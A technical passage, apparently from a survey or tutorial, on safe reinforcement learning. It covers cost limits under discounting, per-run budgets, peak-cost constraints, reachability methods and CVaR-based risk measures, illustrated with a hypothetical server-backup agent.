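Such differences can come from an agent's starting situation as well as from randomness. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum in a task they designed to make performance conflict with safety. The physics was deterministic, but the starting position varied. CPO and a price-based method both learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average cost was acceptable but the cost of individual runs varied widely. The server agent could similarly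 neglect backups for the customers whose backups slow it down most, while carefully backing up everyone else's data.

### Late costs and negative costs

Discounting weakens the limit in a less visible way. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 times as much as the same cost at the start. An agent that is safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the next 500 has a discounted total cost of about 0.65. Under a limit of 25, an agent could be safe for the first 138 steps, unsafe for the remaining 862, and still comply.

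This calculation would be correct if each step had a 1% chance of being the last, since most runs would never reach the later steps. It makes little sense for a run that always lasts 1,000 steps. Discounting is still useful in training because it keeps the total finite over unlimited horizons and makes approximation errors easier to control. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 preserves about 90% of the weight of step 1,000, but it also raises the bound on the neural network's error from $100\varepsilon$ to $10{,}000\varepsilon$. Discounting also changes what a limit on violations means. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) notes that if unsafe states cost 1 and others cost 0, the CMDP limit bounds a discounted probability of violation, and violations can still happen after deployment.

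For finite runs, the simplest alternative is an undiscounted sum, which Vignola and colleagues use. For tasks with no natural end, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues limit the average cost per step over an unlimited run, as does *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026). Early and late steps then count equally, but a finite period of danger has no effect on the average. A server agent that was unsafe for its first 1,000 hours and safe from then on would have a long-run average cost of zero.

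Negative costs cause a different problem by letting safe behavior offset dangerous behavior. A designer might assign a cost of 1 to each dangerous hour and -0.01 to each safe hour, perhaps to encourage good habits. Ignoring discounting, 100 safe hours then cancel one dangerous hour.

Curi and colleagues face this problem when they use the expected total cost from a state onwards to judge whether the state itself is safe. They address it by lowering the threshold. If $C_{\min}$ is the lowest total the agent could reach, a state that costs at least 1 now must have a total of at least $1 + \gamma C_{\min}$, so any state with a smaller total is safe. With credits of 0.01 per step and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $C_{\min}$ can be as low as $-1$, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.01.

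Requiring costs of zero or more, as many methods do, would be simpler, but it doesn't by itself stop safe hours from offsetting dangerous ones. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that a trainer can always meet this requirement by adding a constant to every cost and raising the limit to match. In runs of fixed length, this leaves the gap between each run's total and the limit unchanged, so safe hours still make room for dangerous ones under the larger limit. To prevent this, the trainer has to remove the credits for safe hours rather than shift all the costs upward.

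### Showing the agent what it has spent

To keep every run within its limit, an agent generally needs to know how much cost it has already incurred. Mhamed and Gu illustrate this with two states, 10 steps and a limit of 5. In a version of their example, the agent starts on a live system, where each step earns a reward of 1 and costs 1. It can leave for a safe copy, where it earns nothing, costs nothing and has to stay. (The move has to be one-way. An agent that could return would only need to alternate between the two, which takes no memory.)

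The best plan is to work on the live system for exactly five steps and then leave. But an agent that sees only "live" or "copy" cannot tell the first step from the fifth, so it has to use the same probability of staying each time. If that probability is about 83%, it averages five live steps and satisfies the CMDP limit, but about 40% of its runs exceed five steps and 19% spend all ten on the live system. To stay within the limit in every run, it must leave at the first opportunity, for a reward of 1 instead of 5. If it can also see its accumulated cost, it can leave after exactly five steps and earn 5 in every run.

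Sauté RL builds on this idea. It adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to what the agent observes, starting from $z_0 = d$. Without discounting, the update is simply

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t,a_t),$$

and the agent receives a heavy penalty at every step with $z_t < 0$. Since costs can't be negative, the agent can never win back budget it has spent, so a run that ends within budget was within budget throughout. If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would have to overspend with probability zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy is also the best one that keeps within budget in every run, apart from events of probability zero. The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone, so it works with many existing algorithms. An operator can also change the budget without retraining, provided the agent trained on a range of budgets.

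Real training needs a finite penalty, which makes the guarantee approximate. A bound by Jiang and colleagues, who also track accumulated cost, shows how approximate. Suppose a run that exceeds the limit $d$ pays $\lambda$ for each unit of its total cost. Let $R_{\text{free}}$ be the best reward with no limit and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the best reward of a policy that never exceeds it. The optimal agent does at least as well as the never-exceeding policy, which pays no penalty, so its expected penalty is at most $R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}$. Every run over the limit pays at least $\lambda d$. Therefore

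$$\Pr(\text{total cost} > d) \le \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda d}.$$

If the two rewards are 100 and 80 and the limit is 5, a penalty of 400 guarantees a probability of at most 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% requires a penalty of 40,000. Very large penalties can interfere with learning. In the double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that raising their penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying runs, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

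### What the experiments found

Sootla and colleagues compared the methods on several simulated robots. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region, with a budget of 10. In Point Goal, a small robot has to reach a goal next to an unsafe area, with a budget of 20. These are the total safety costs per run:

| Method | Reacher: mean | Reacher: 90th / 99th percentile | Point Goal: mean | Point Goal: 90th / 99th percentile |
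|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.15 | 19.14 / 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 / 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 / 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 / 58.04 |
| Adjusted price | 6.44 | 12.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 / 55.05 |
| Sauté | 4.51 | 8.78 / 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Reacher is a better test than Point Goal, although its figures look less dramatic. In Point Goal, even the agent with no limit had an average cost below 20, so a limit on the average did not require the other methods to change anything. The limit did matter in Reacher, where CPO brought the average down to 9.95, almost exactly on budget. Even so, at least a tenth of CPO's runs cost 11.69 or more, while Sauté kept at least 99% of its runs within budget. Sauté's task score was slightly worse, at −61.35 compared with −60.88 for CPO.

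Sauté was not perfect in Point Goal either. If at least 99% of runs had zero cost and the mean was 0.19, the rest must have averaged about 19 or more. In separate tests of the trained policies, a few runs exceeded the budget. The comparison is also limited because the table's figures come from training data and the price-based method had not converged on Reacher. Sauté added up costs without discounting, while the other methods had a default discount factor of 0.99, so some of its advantage may come from that difference.

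How much the agent gains from seeing its budget depends on the task. When Sootla and colleagues hid the budget in the double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, the agent acted cautiously, left much of the budget unused and performed worse. Hiding it made little difference with a single pendulum, where all runs began near the same position and used up the budget at a similar rate. Mhamed and Gu trained a simulated ball to move as fast as possible, with a cost for every step above a set speed. The version that could see its accumulated cost learned faster and then held a steady speed. The other version sped up and later slowed down, but the two ended with similar rewards.

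Letting the agent see the budget can help even when the limit applies only to the average cost. Jiang and colleagues tested this on an 8-by-8 grid with pits, where the agent's moves did not go as intended 5% of the time. Their two algorithms met a limit of 2 on the expected cost after about 1,000 episodes. Two earlier methods did not, and one averaged more than twice the limit.

A limit on every run is sometimes impossible to meet. Similar tests usually place the unsafe area at random, but Sootla and colleagues fixed its position in their Point Goal task to avoid unsolvable problems. The server company can't always rule out such problems. If it sets a budget of 25 hours without a backup and lets the agent see how many are left, it can reasonably expect every run to comply. But if it sets a limit of zero database losses, the agent would see an untouched budget until the moment of the loss,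 and neither of its plans could meet the limit in every run because both carry some hazard in every hour. An ordinary CMDP limit without discounting suits this loss better, since it can cap the probability of catastrophe directly.

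## How can training limit the worst moment?

Under a limit on total cost, an agent can make up for one terrible hour with many clean ones. A peak limit rules this out because only the worst hour counts. The trainer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$\max_{0 \le t \le T} c(s_t,a_t) \le b \quad \text{in every run},$$

where $b$ is the highest cost allowed at any step. Standard training methods rely on sums, so the first difficulty is getting them to handle a maximum.

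### Replacing a sum with a maximum

Most learning algorithms estimate a value for each state, which summarizes what will happen from there on. For total cost, the value is the cost now plus the value of the next state. For peak cost, it is whichever of the two is larger:

$$V_{\text{sum}}(s_t) = c_t + V_{\text{sum}}(s_{t+1}), \qquad V_{\text{peak}}(s_t) = \max\{c_t,\; V_{\text{peak}}(s_{t+1})\}.$$

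Suppose the server agent works for four hours, and the cost of each hour is the percentage of customer files without a backup. The values come from working backwards from hour 4:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Total from this hour on | 120 | 110 | 50 | 30 |
| Peak from this hour on | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Highest cost so far | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
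| Increase in the highest cost | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The peak value in hour 1 is already 60, so training can discourage whatever the agent did in hour 1 that led to the bad second hour.

For runs with no fixed end, the recursion needs discounting to settle on an answer. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$V(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \gamma \max\{c_t,\; V(s_{t+1})\}.$$

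Discounting understates future peaks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in hour 1 is 55 rather than 60, so the run would appear to satisfy a limit of 58. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a peak 100 steps away, with no cost before it, counts for only 37% of its size. Setting $\gamma = 1$ avoids the problem and is possible when runs are finite.

Randomness causes another error, because the recursion compares the current cost with the average of the possible next values. If the cost is 50 now and is equally likely to be 0 or 100 next hour, the recursion (without discounting) gives a peak of 50, but the average peak is 75, and half of the runs reach 100.

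The error disappears if the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Once a run reaches an unsafe state, the peak is 1 and nothing later can raise it; until then, the peak depends only on what comes later. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) use this fact to learn the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe, which is equal to the average peak for this cost.

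### Remembering the worst cost so far

If an agent has already left 60% of files without a backup, another hour at 50% doesn't raise its peak, but the same hour would raise the peak from zero to 50% in a run where every file had been backed up. *To the Max* (2024) makes the equivalent point that, for agents that try to maximise their single highest reward, the best action depends on the highest reward so far as well as the current state.

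Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore add the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the agent's state. Each step is charged only for the amount by which it exceeds the old maximum:

$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\, 0\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t .$$

If costs are never negative and $M_0 = 0$, the increases add up to the peak. In the four-hour run they are 10, 50, 0 and 0, which total 60. Like the remaining budget in Sauté RL, the extra variable turns an awkward limit into a sum that existing methods can handle.

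Zhao and colleagues use the sum to adapt the theory behind CPO. They prove a bound on how much the expected peak can rise when the policy changes slightly, then look for updates that keep this bound under the limit. The safety margin in the bound grows with the length of the run. In one test, the bound exceeded the true expected peak by only about 0.001, when that peak was between 0.01 and 0.05. Setting a separate limit for every step would need much more computation, which would grow almost with the cube of the run length.

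The increases are hard to learn from because every step after the peak has a target of zero. Zhao and colleagues discarded enough zero targets to balance them with the non-zero ones. In a drone test, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero, while repeating the non-zero targets instead didn't help much.

In simulated tests with walking, swimming and flying robots, the paper's method reached nearly zero cost without giving up reward. CPO and several penalty-based methods did not, even with their cost limits set to zero. This is good evidence for the training method but weak evidence about whether to limit peaks or totals. When costs can't be negative, an expected total of zero and an expected peak of zero both require that violations have probability zero, so all the methods had the same target.

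In these tests, one method had the lowest cost per step on a humanoid robot but a higher total cost per run than several others. The robot took longer routes around the hazards, so cost accumulated over more steps.

### When it is already too late

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A limit on the current distance would detect the danger too late.

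Reachability methods learn which states still leave a way out. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the safe set, where nothing is wrong yet, from the feasible set, where some policy can keep the agent safe from then on. Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ is unsafe. The smallest worst violation the agent can achieve is

$$V^*(s) = \max\{h(s),\; \min_a V^*(s')\},$$

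where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The feasible set consists of the states with $V^*(s) \le 0$. The agent needs to take the safest action only at the edge of this set. Further inside, it can pursue reward.

Their method learns a single policy whose objective depends on the starting state. From feasible starting states, the policy maximises reward while keeping the worst future violation at zero or below. From the others, it minimises that violation. Each starting state needs its own penalty per unit of violation, because a safety margin in one state can't compensate for a crash in another. The trainer has to cap these penalties, or they would grow without limit in states where a violation is unavoidable. The method can also enforce a total budget by treating any state with a negative remaining budget as unsafe.

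Yu and colleagues assume that each action has one definite result. Ganai and colleagues point out that in a random environment, even the best policy may have some chance of a violation from most states, so a feasible set that requires zero risk could be too small to be useful. They also criticise the maximum as a training signal. If a policy reduces every violation except the largest, the peak value doesn't change in any of the states leading up to that violation, so the agent gets no credit for the improvement. And an agent that is already committing a violation can commit any number of smaller ones without making its score worse.

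They return to the sum when the agent can't avoid a violation. From feasible states, the agent must have an expected total cost of zero, which means it never violates the limit. From infeasible states, it minimises the discounted total cost, which gives it a reason to recover quickly. They prove that, in deterministic environments, the agent returns to the feasible set whenever it can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), a more recent reachability method, still minimises the worst future violation from infeasible states.

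Both earlier methods did badly in a comparison in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026). One test was GridWorld, a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent had to get around a wall of three unsafe cells. The other was a simplified version of CarGoal, in which a simulated car had to get past eight hazard zones. The agent could choose between a Normal mode and a Shield mode, which blocked any move into a hazard but slowed the agent's progress toward its goal. In GridWorld, an agent passing the end of the wall in Normal mode had at least a 10% chance of slipping into an unsafe cell.

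Lin and colleagues trained each method with the same 100 random seeds and counted violations over at most 60 decisions. Their own method had a violation probability of exactly zero and usually reached the goal. The methods from Yu and colleagues and from Ganai and colleagues had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often. The violations were avoidable, since an agent that always used Shield could never enter a hazard.

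The result is a reason for caution about using reachability methods in noisy environments, but the comparison wasn't neutral. Lin and colleagues designed the winning method, Yu and colleagues built theirs for deterministic environments, and both losing methods optimised discounted reward. The winning method's safety objective is the long-run rate of survival, not a peak limit. Maximising that rate amounts to minimising the hazard rate over an unlimited horizon.

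### Staying safe during training

Crashing while learning to avoid crashes may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, therefore separates methods that satisfy a limit at every step after training from methods that also satisfy it during training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind requires some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves.

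Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, show how much knowledge one such guarantee takes. Their agent works backwards from the end of the run to find actions that can lead only to states it believes are safe. It never breaks the limit, and its average shortfall in reward per run shrinks towards zero. The proof makes three assumptions:

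- The agent starts with a known safe way to complete a run. Otherwise, nothing could protect it in the first run.
- It knows which states can follow each action, though not their probabilities. If it overlooked a dangerous outcome, it would eventually suffer it. If it feared an impossible one, it might never try the best action.
- Transition probabilities and safety costs are linear functions of known features, which allows the agent to judge untried actions from the ones it has tried. A different linear model, common in learning theory, makes every state reachable from every other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones.

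Training behind a safety filter is more practical. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) train robots behind a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. With the filter alone, the robots would come to depend on it, because they would never experience the results of their mistakes. So the researchers calculate an "imaginary cost", which measures how much more dangerous the proposed action would have been than the corrected one, and train the robots to keep its maximum at zero. The robots can then act without the filter. The method needs an accurate simulator during training, deterministic dynamics and an environment where at most one obstacle is dangerous at a time.

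Under some kinds of noise, no method can keep a system safe. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives an example in which even the best action leaves at least a 30% chance of failure at each step, so the system has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten steps. Because disturbances of unlimited size can make it impossible to guarantee safety indefinitely, the paper instead bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

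### When no price gives the right policy

Yu and colleagues used penalties to enforce their limits, but nobody had shown that penalties work for peaks as they do for expected total cost. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that penalties can fail even in an environment with two states, one of which is the end of the run.

At each step, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping earns 4, costs nothing and ends the run. Continuing earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and brings the agent back to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on the expected peak is 0.4. Suppose the agent stops with probability $p$ at each step. Its run has a peak of 0.5 unless it stops immediately, so

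$$\text{expected peak} = \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad \text{expected reward} = \frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

The limit requires $p \ge 0.2$. Reward falls as $p$ rises, so the best allowed policy has $p = 0.2$ and earns about 25.7.

With a price in place of the limit, the upper bound on reward is lowest at 152:

| Policy | Reward | Expected peak | Score at a price of 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 80 | 0.5 | 64.8 |
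| Stop with probability 0.2 at each step | 25.7 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| Stop immediately | 4 | 0 | 64.8 |

No penalty weight leads the trainer to the best allowed policy. Below a threshold weight, never stopping scores highest, and above it, stopping immediately does. The duality gap is about 39.1.

Prices work for total cost because it depends only on the occupation measure. Peaks also depend on how the agent's actions are divided among runs. Suppose an agent flips a biased coin before each run. With probability 0.8 it never stops during the run, and otherwise it stops immediately. Its expected reward is 64.8 and its expected peak is 0.4. An agent that instead stops with about 2.4% probability at each step has the same occupation measure, and therefore the same expected reward and total cost. But almost all of its runs include at least one costly step, so its expected peak is 0.49. The set of occupation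 measures that satisfy the peak limit therefore isn't convex.

The coin flip also closes the gap in this example, since it achieves the bound of 64.8 within the limit. But 80% of its runs have a peak of 0.5, as do 80% of the runs of the "best allowed policy". If the limit of 0.4 applied to every run, the agent would have to stop immediately and earn 4. The counterexample limits the average peak, which is equivalent to limiting the peak of every run only when nothing is random.

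To avoid prices, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues solve a surrogate problem. Write the objective as a loss $J(\pi)$ to be minimised, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The surrogate is

$$\min_\pi \max\left\{\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta},\; V_{\text{peak}}(\pi) - b\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is a large constant. They take both quantities under the worst plausible version of the environment, since a simulator never matches reality exactly. The best policy that satisfies the original limit has no excess peak, so its surrogate score is its loss divided by $\beta$. The surrogate's optimal policy must do at least as well on both terms. Its loss is therefore no higher, and its peak exceeds the limit by at most $1/(\beta(1-\gamma))$. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the excess below 0.1 requires $\beta$ to be at least 1,000.

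In each round, their algorithm improves whichever term is larger. The guarantee applies to the exact solution, and they leave the question of the algorithm's convergence to future work.

The tests used two simulated tasks, with gravity varied at random. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole and is supposed to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The cost was the cart's distance from the centre once it left that region, or 10 if the run ended before step 450 of 500. In HalfCheetah, a running robot incurred a cost when the torque on any joint exceeded 0.5.

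| | CartPole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Peak limit $b$ | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Constant $\beta$ | 25 | 30,000 |
| Gravity noise in training | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gravity noise in testing | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Peak cost in testing | 0 | below 0.1 |

The full method had the best test results on both tasks. On CartPole, the surrogate trained without gravity noise also stayed under the limit, while a penalty-based method exceeded it. On HalfCheetah, the full method earned less reward than some other methods during training but the most in testing.

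CartPole was the harder test of robustness because gravity varied more in testing than in training, but its cost limit was loose. A cart 1.9 units from the centre is well outside the intended region but has a cost of only 1.9, which the limit allows. And with a discount factor of 0.99, a $\beta$ of 25 would guarantee only that the peak is at most 4 above the limit.

The experiments also don't show that the duality gap causes trouble in practice. In the HalfCheetah trials, the penalty-based method limited cumulative cost, so it was solving a different problem. Yu and colleagues' method, which does penalize peaks, stayed safe during training and earned more reward than the full method in those trials.

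### What a peak limit promises

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue for peak limits because a single large violation can be catastrophic even when the total is small. Yu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep a safe distance at every moment rather than on average. The argument is convincing when harm begins at a threshold, as with a collision or a pressure that bursts a tank. It is weaker when smaller violations also do damage, since an agent can stay just below the limit indefinitely.

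It also applies to costs more easily than to hazard rates. Crossing a cost threshold can itself be the catastrophe, whereas an hour with a high hazard rate may pass without harm. Even with a low ceiling on the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe can keep growing with the horizon, as it does under the steady plan.

Averaging the peak over runs weakens the guarantee further. If the company requires the peak share of files without a backup to average at most 20% across runs, the agent can still leave every file without a backup at some point in a fifth of its runs, provided every file stays backed up throughout the others. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting the average peak plus a multiple of the peak's variance. Whatever the distribution of peaks, the chance that a run's peak is more than $m$ standard deviations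 above the average is at most $1/(1+m^2)$.

The method doesn't require knowledge of how the environment works, but high confidence requires a wide margin, about ten standard deviations for a 99% guarantee. If the average peak is 5% of files and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the company can be 99% sure only that a run's peak will stay below about 35%.

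## Does averaging over the worst runs (CVaR) resolve the choice?

CVaR averages only the worst runs, so good runs can't offset them as they can under a limit on the average total or average peak. This settles how to weigh runs against each other, but the designer still has to decide how to score each run, for example by its total or its peak risk. For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, CVaR is just the probability of catastrophe multiplied by a constant, up to a ceiling.

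### Value at risk and CVaR

CVaR grew out of an older measure from finance, *value at risk* (VaR). VaR at 5% is the lowest cost that no more than 5% of runs exceed. Suppose that of the server company's 100 runs, 90 had no downtime, six had 10 hours and four had 100 hours. The VaR at 5% is 10 hours, because only four runs exceeded it. It would still be 10 hours if the servers had been down for all 1,000 hours in each of those four runs.

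CVaR at 5% averages the worst five runs, four with 100 hours and one with 10, which gives 82 hours. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that the same number comes out of a minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(C) = \min_q \Big\{\, q + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-q,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of worst runs being averaged and $q$ is a trial threshold. Raising $q$ by an hour adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about $\Pr(C>q)/a$ from the second, so the total falls as long as more than a fraction $a$ of runs exceed $q$. The $q$ that minimizes the total is the VaR. In the example, the total is 92 at $q=0$, 82 at $q=10$ and 100 at $q=100$.

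With this formula, a trainer can improve the worst runs without first identifying them, by adjusting the policy and $q$ together and estimating the expectation from sampled runs. For investment portfolios, whose losses are linear in the amounts invested, every local minimum of the joint problem is also a global minimum, but this isn't guaranteed for neural-network policies.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that if losses follow a normal distribution and the required return is binding, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance selects the same portfolio. An agent's safety losses are seldom normally distributed. Most runs have no loss and a few have a large one, and the measures diverge on distributions like this.

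### Coherence

People often recommend CVaR because it is *coherent*. The term comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have. Stated for costs, they are:

- If one policy never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a certain cost of 10 hours adds 10 to the risk.
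- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last one. Suppose the company has two databases, each with an independent 4% chance of loss. The VaR at 5% is zero for each, so two teams could each report zero risk. But the chance of losing at least one is 7.8%, so the VaR of the pair is one database. With CVaR at 5%, each database has a risk of 0.80 and the pair about 1.03, less than the sum of 1.60.

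Coherence is a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but other measures are coherent too. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) lists several that satisfy equivalent conditions, including the ordinary expected cost and the worst possible outcome. Coherence also doesn't determine how costs are assigned to outcomes. If five simultaneous bank failures do more than five times the damage of one, the designer has to include the extra damage in the cost.

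### Totals or peaks, again

Suppose two policies keep every file backed up in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the first leaves 10% of files without a backup for 100 hours, and the second leaves all of them without one for 5 hours. If we score each run by its total, in percentage points times hours, CVaR at 5% is 1,000 for the first policy and 500 for the second. If we score each run by its peak, CVaR is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. The ranking reverses, as it did for the steady and spiky plans.

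To apply CVaR to the peak, *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) tracks the highest cost so far, as Zhao and colleagues did, and calls a starting state safe if some policy can keep the CVaR of the peak below a limit from there. Chapman and colleagues avoid the extra variable by proving that the CVaR of a peak is at most a scaled logarithm of an expected total. One bound of this form, for any $k>0$, is

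$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(\max_t c_t\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t e^{k c_t}\Big]\Big).$$

To see why, write $Y$ for a run's peak. The exponential is convex, so $e^{k\,\mathrm{CVaR}}$ is at most the average of $e^{kY}$ over the worst runs, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{kY}]/a$. Since $e^{kY}$ is one of the terms in the sum, and all the terms are positive, it is at most the sum. An ordinary algorithm for minimizing total cost can therefore lower the bound. But if every step of every run has the same cost, the bound is too high by $\log(T/a)/k$. For 1,000 steps and the worst 5% of runs, with costs between 0 and 1, reducing that error to 0.1 takes $k \approx 100$. The sum can then contain terms as large as $10^{43}$, so a few runs would dominate any estimate of it.

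### Yes-or-no catastrophes

Now score each run 1 if it ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe. If $p$ is below $a$, the worst fraction $a$ contains every catastrophe plus some clean runs, so its average is $p/a$. If $p$ is $a$ or more, the worst runs are all catastrophes and the average is 1. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min(1,\; p/a).$$

The minimisation gives the same answer. Between $q=0$ and $q=1$ the expression is a straight line from $p/a$ to 1, so its minimum is the smaller of those two values.

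Below the threshold, CVaR ranks policies exactly as probability does. Keeping CVaR at 5% under 0.1 means keeping $p$ under 0.5%, so the company could just as well set that limit on $p$ directly. Above the threshold, CVaR is 1 whether a policy fails in 6% of runs or in all of them. This is a problem early in training, when an agent may fail most of the time, because cutting its failure rate from 90% to 50% doesn't improve its score. Whether a policy crosses the threshold also depends on the horizon. The steady plan's probability of catastrophe reaches 5% after about 5,130 hours, or seven months, and its CVaR at 5% stays at 1 from then on.

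This case also needs a careful definition of CVaR. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) shows that most definitions of the measure agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps, and that some are then no longer coherent. The loss from a yes-or-no catastrophe has a distribution made up entirely of jumps. Under the steady plan, which loses the database in 1% of runs, the VaR at 5% is zero. Averaging every run at or above the VaR gives 0.01, since all runs qualify, while averaging only the runs strictly above it gives 1. The correct figure is 0.20, because the worst 5% consists of the 1% of runs that lose the database and another 4% that don't. Rockafellar and Uryasev's original paper assumed there were no jumps, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to losses that have them.

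The tail is also hard to estimate. A thousand runs contain only ten from the worst 1%, and *SteinGate* adds that every policy update changes the distribution those ten came from. Its method divides each run's total cost by the budget, caps the result at 1, and compares the distribution of these scores with a reference distribution that the user has declared acceptable. Training improves reward while the two distributions are close enough, and otherwise only reduces cost. Because of the cap, a run at 100 times the budget counts the same as one slightly over it, so the method loses the sensitivity to severity that made CVaR better than VaR.

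### The whole run or each step

So far CVaR has applied once, to a finished run. This is *static* CVaR. But a run unfolds over time, and Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, argued that risk over several periods raises new questions, partly because information arrives along the way. *Nested* CVaR applies the measure afresh at every step, to the next cost plus the risk that remains after it:

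$$\rho = \mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(c_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_a(c_2 + \mathrm{CVaR}_a(c_3 + \dots))\big),$$

where each inner CVaR takes account of what has happened up to that point.

Despite its name, nested CVaR at 10% can be far larger than the average over the worst 10% of runs. Take ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a cost of 1. The average total is 1. The worst 10% of runs consist of the 7% with three or more costs, topped up with runs that have two, and their average is about 2.85. For nested CVaR at 10%, the last step alone has a risk of 1, because its 10% chance of a cost fills the worst 10% of outcomes. Each earlier step adds another 1, which brings the total to 10. A run reaches that total only if all ten costs occur, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

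For a catastrophe that ends the run, the gap is much smaller and has a simple form. Let $v_t$ be the nested risk at the start of hour $t$ if the database still exists. The worst fraction $a$ of what can happen next contains all the losses, which make up $h_t$, and fills the rest with survival. So $v_t = h_t/a + (1-h_t/a)\,v_{t+1}$, and working backwards gives

$$\text{nested CVaR} = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\min\Big(1,\frac{h_t}{a}\Big)\Big).$$

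This is the survival formula with every hazard multiplied by $1/a$. Static CVaR instead works out the probability first and multiplies that by $1/a$. The order matters when a single hour is dangerous enough to be comparable with $a$:

| Worst fraction $a$ | Static: steady / spiky | Nested: steady / spiky |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.995 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 1 / 1 | 0.86 / 1 |

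At the 5% and 1% levels, static and nested CVaR both favour the spiky plan, as integrated risk does. At 0.5%, static CVaR can't distinguish between the plans. Nested CVaR favours the steady one, as peak risk does, because the migration's hazard has reached $a$. A nested limit therefore behaves like a limit on integrated risk combined with a ceiling on the hourly hazard.

### Changing the plan halfway

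The main argument for nested measures is *time consistency*. Suppose the server agent finds a corrupted disk in 10% of its runs. It can rebuild the disk, which always causes 10 hours of downtime, or try a quick repair, which causes no downtime 90% of the time and 50 hours otherwise. The company uses CVaR at 10%.

Before the run starts, rebuilding has a CVaR of 10 hours. Quick repair causes 50 hours of downtime in 1% of all runs and none in the rest, so its CVaR is 5 hours, and the company plans on quick repair. Once the disk fails, the worst 10% of the outcomes still possible average 10 hours for rebuilding and 50 for quick repair. The company now wants to switch to rebuilding, even though it knew all the odds in advance.

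A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever two plans have incurred the same losses so far and one will look no riskier than the other tomorrow whatever happens, that plan also looks no riskier today. Static CVaR isn't time-consistent, since in this example rebuilding is never the riskier choice tomorrow but is riskier today. Ruszczyński and Zhang restate a theorem that any time-consistent measure with three basic properties must have the nested form. An operator who insists on time consistency therefore can't use the average over the worst 10% of runs.

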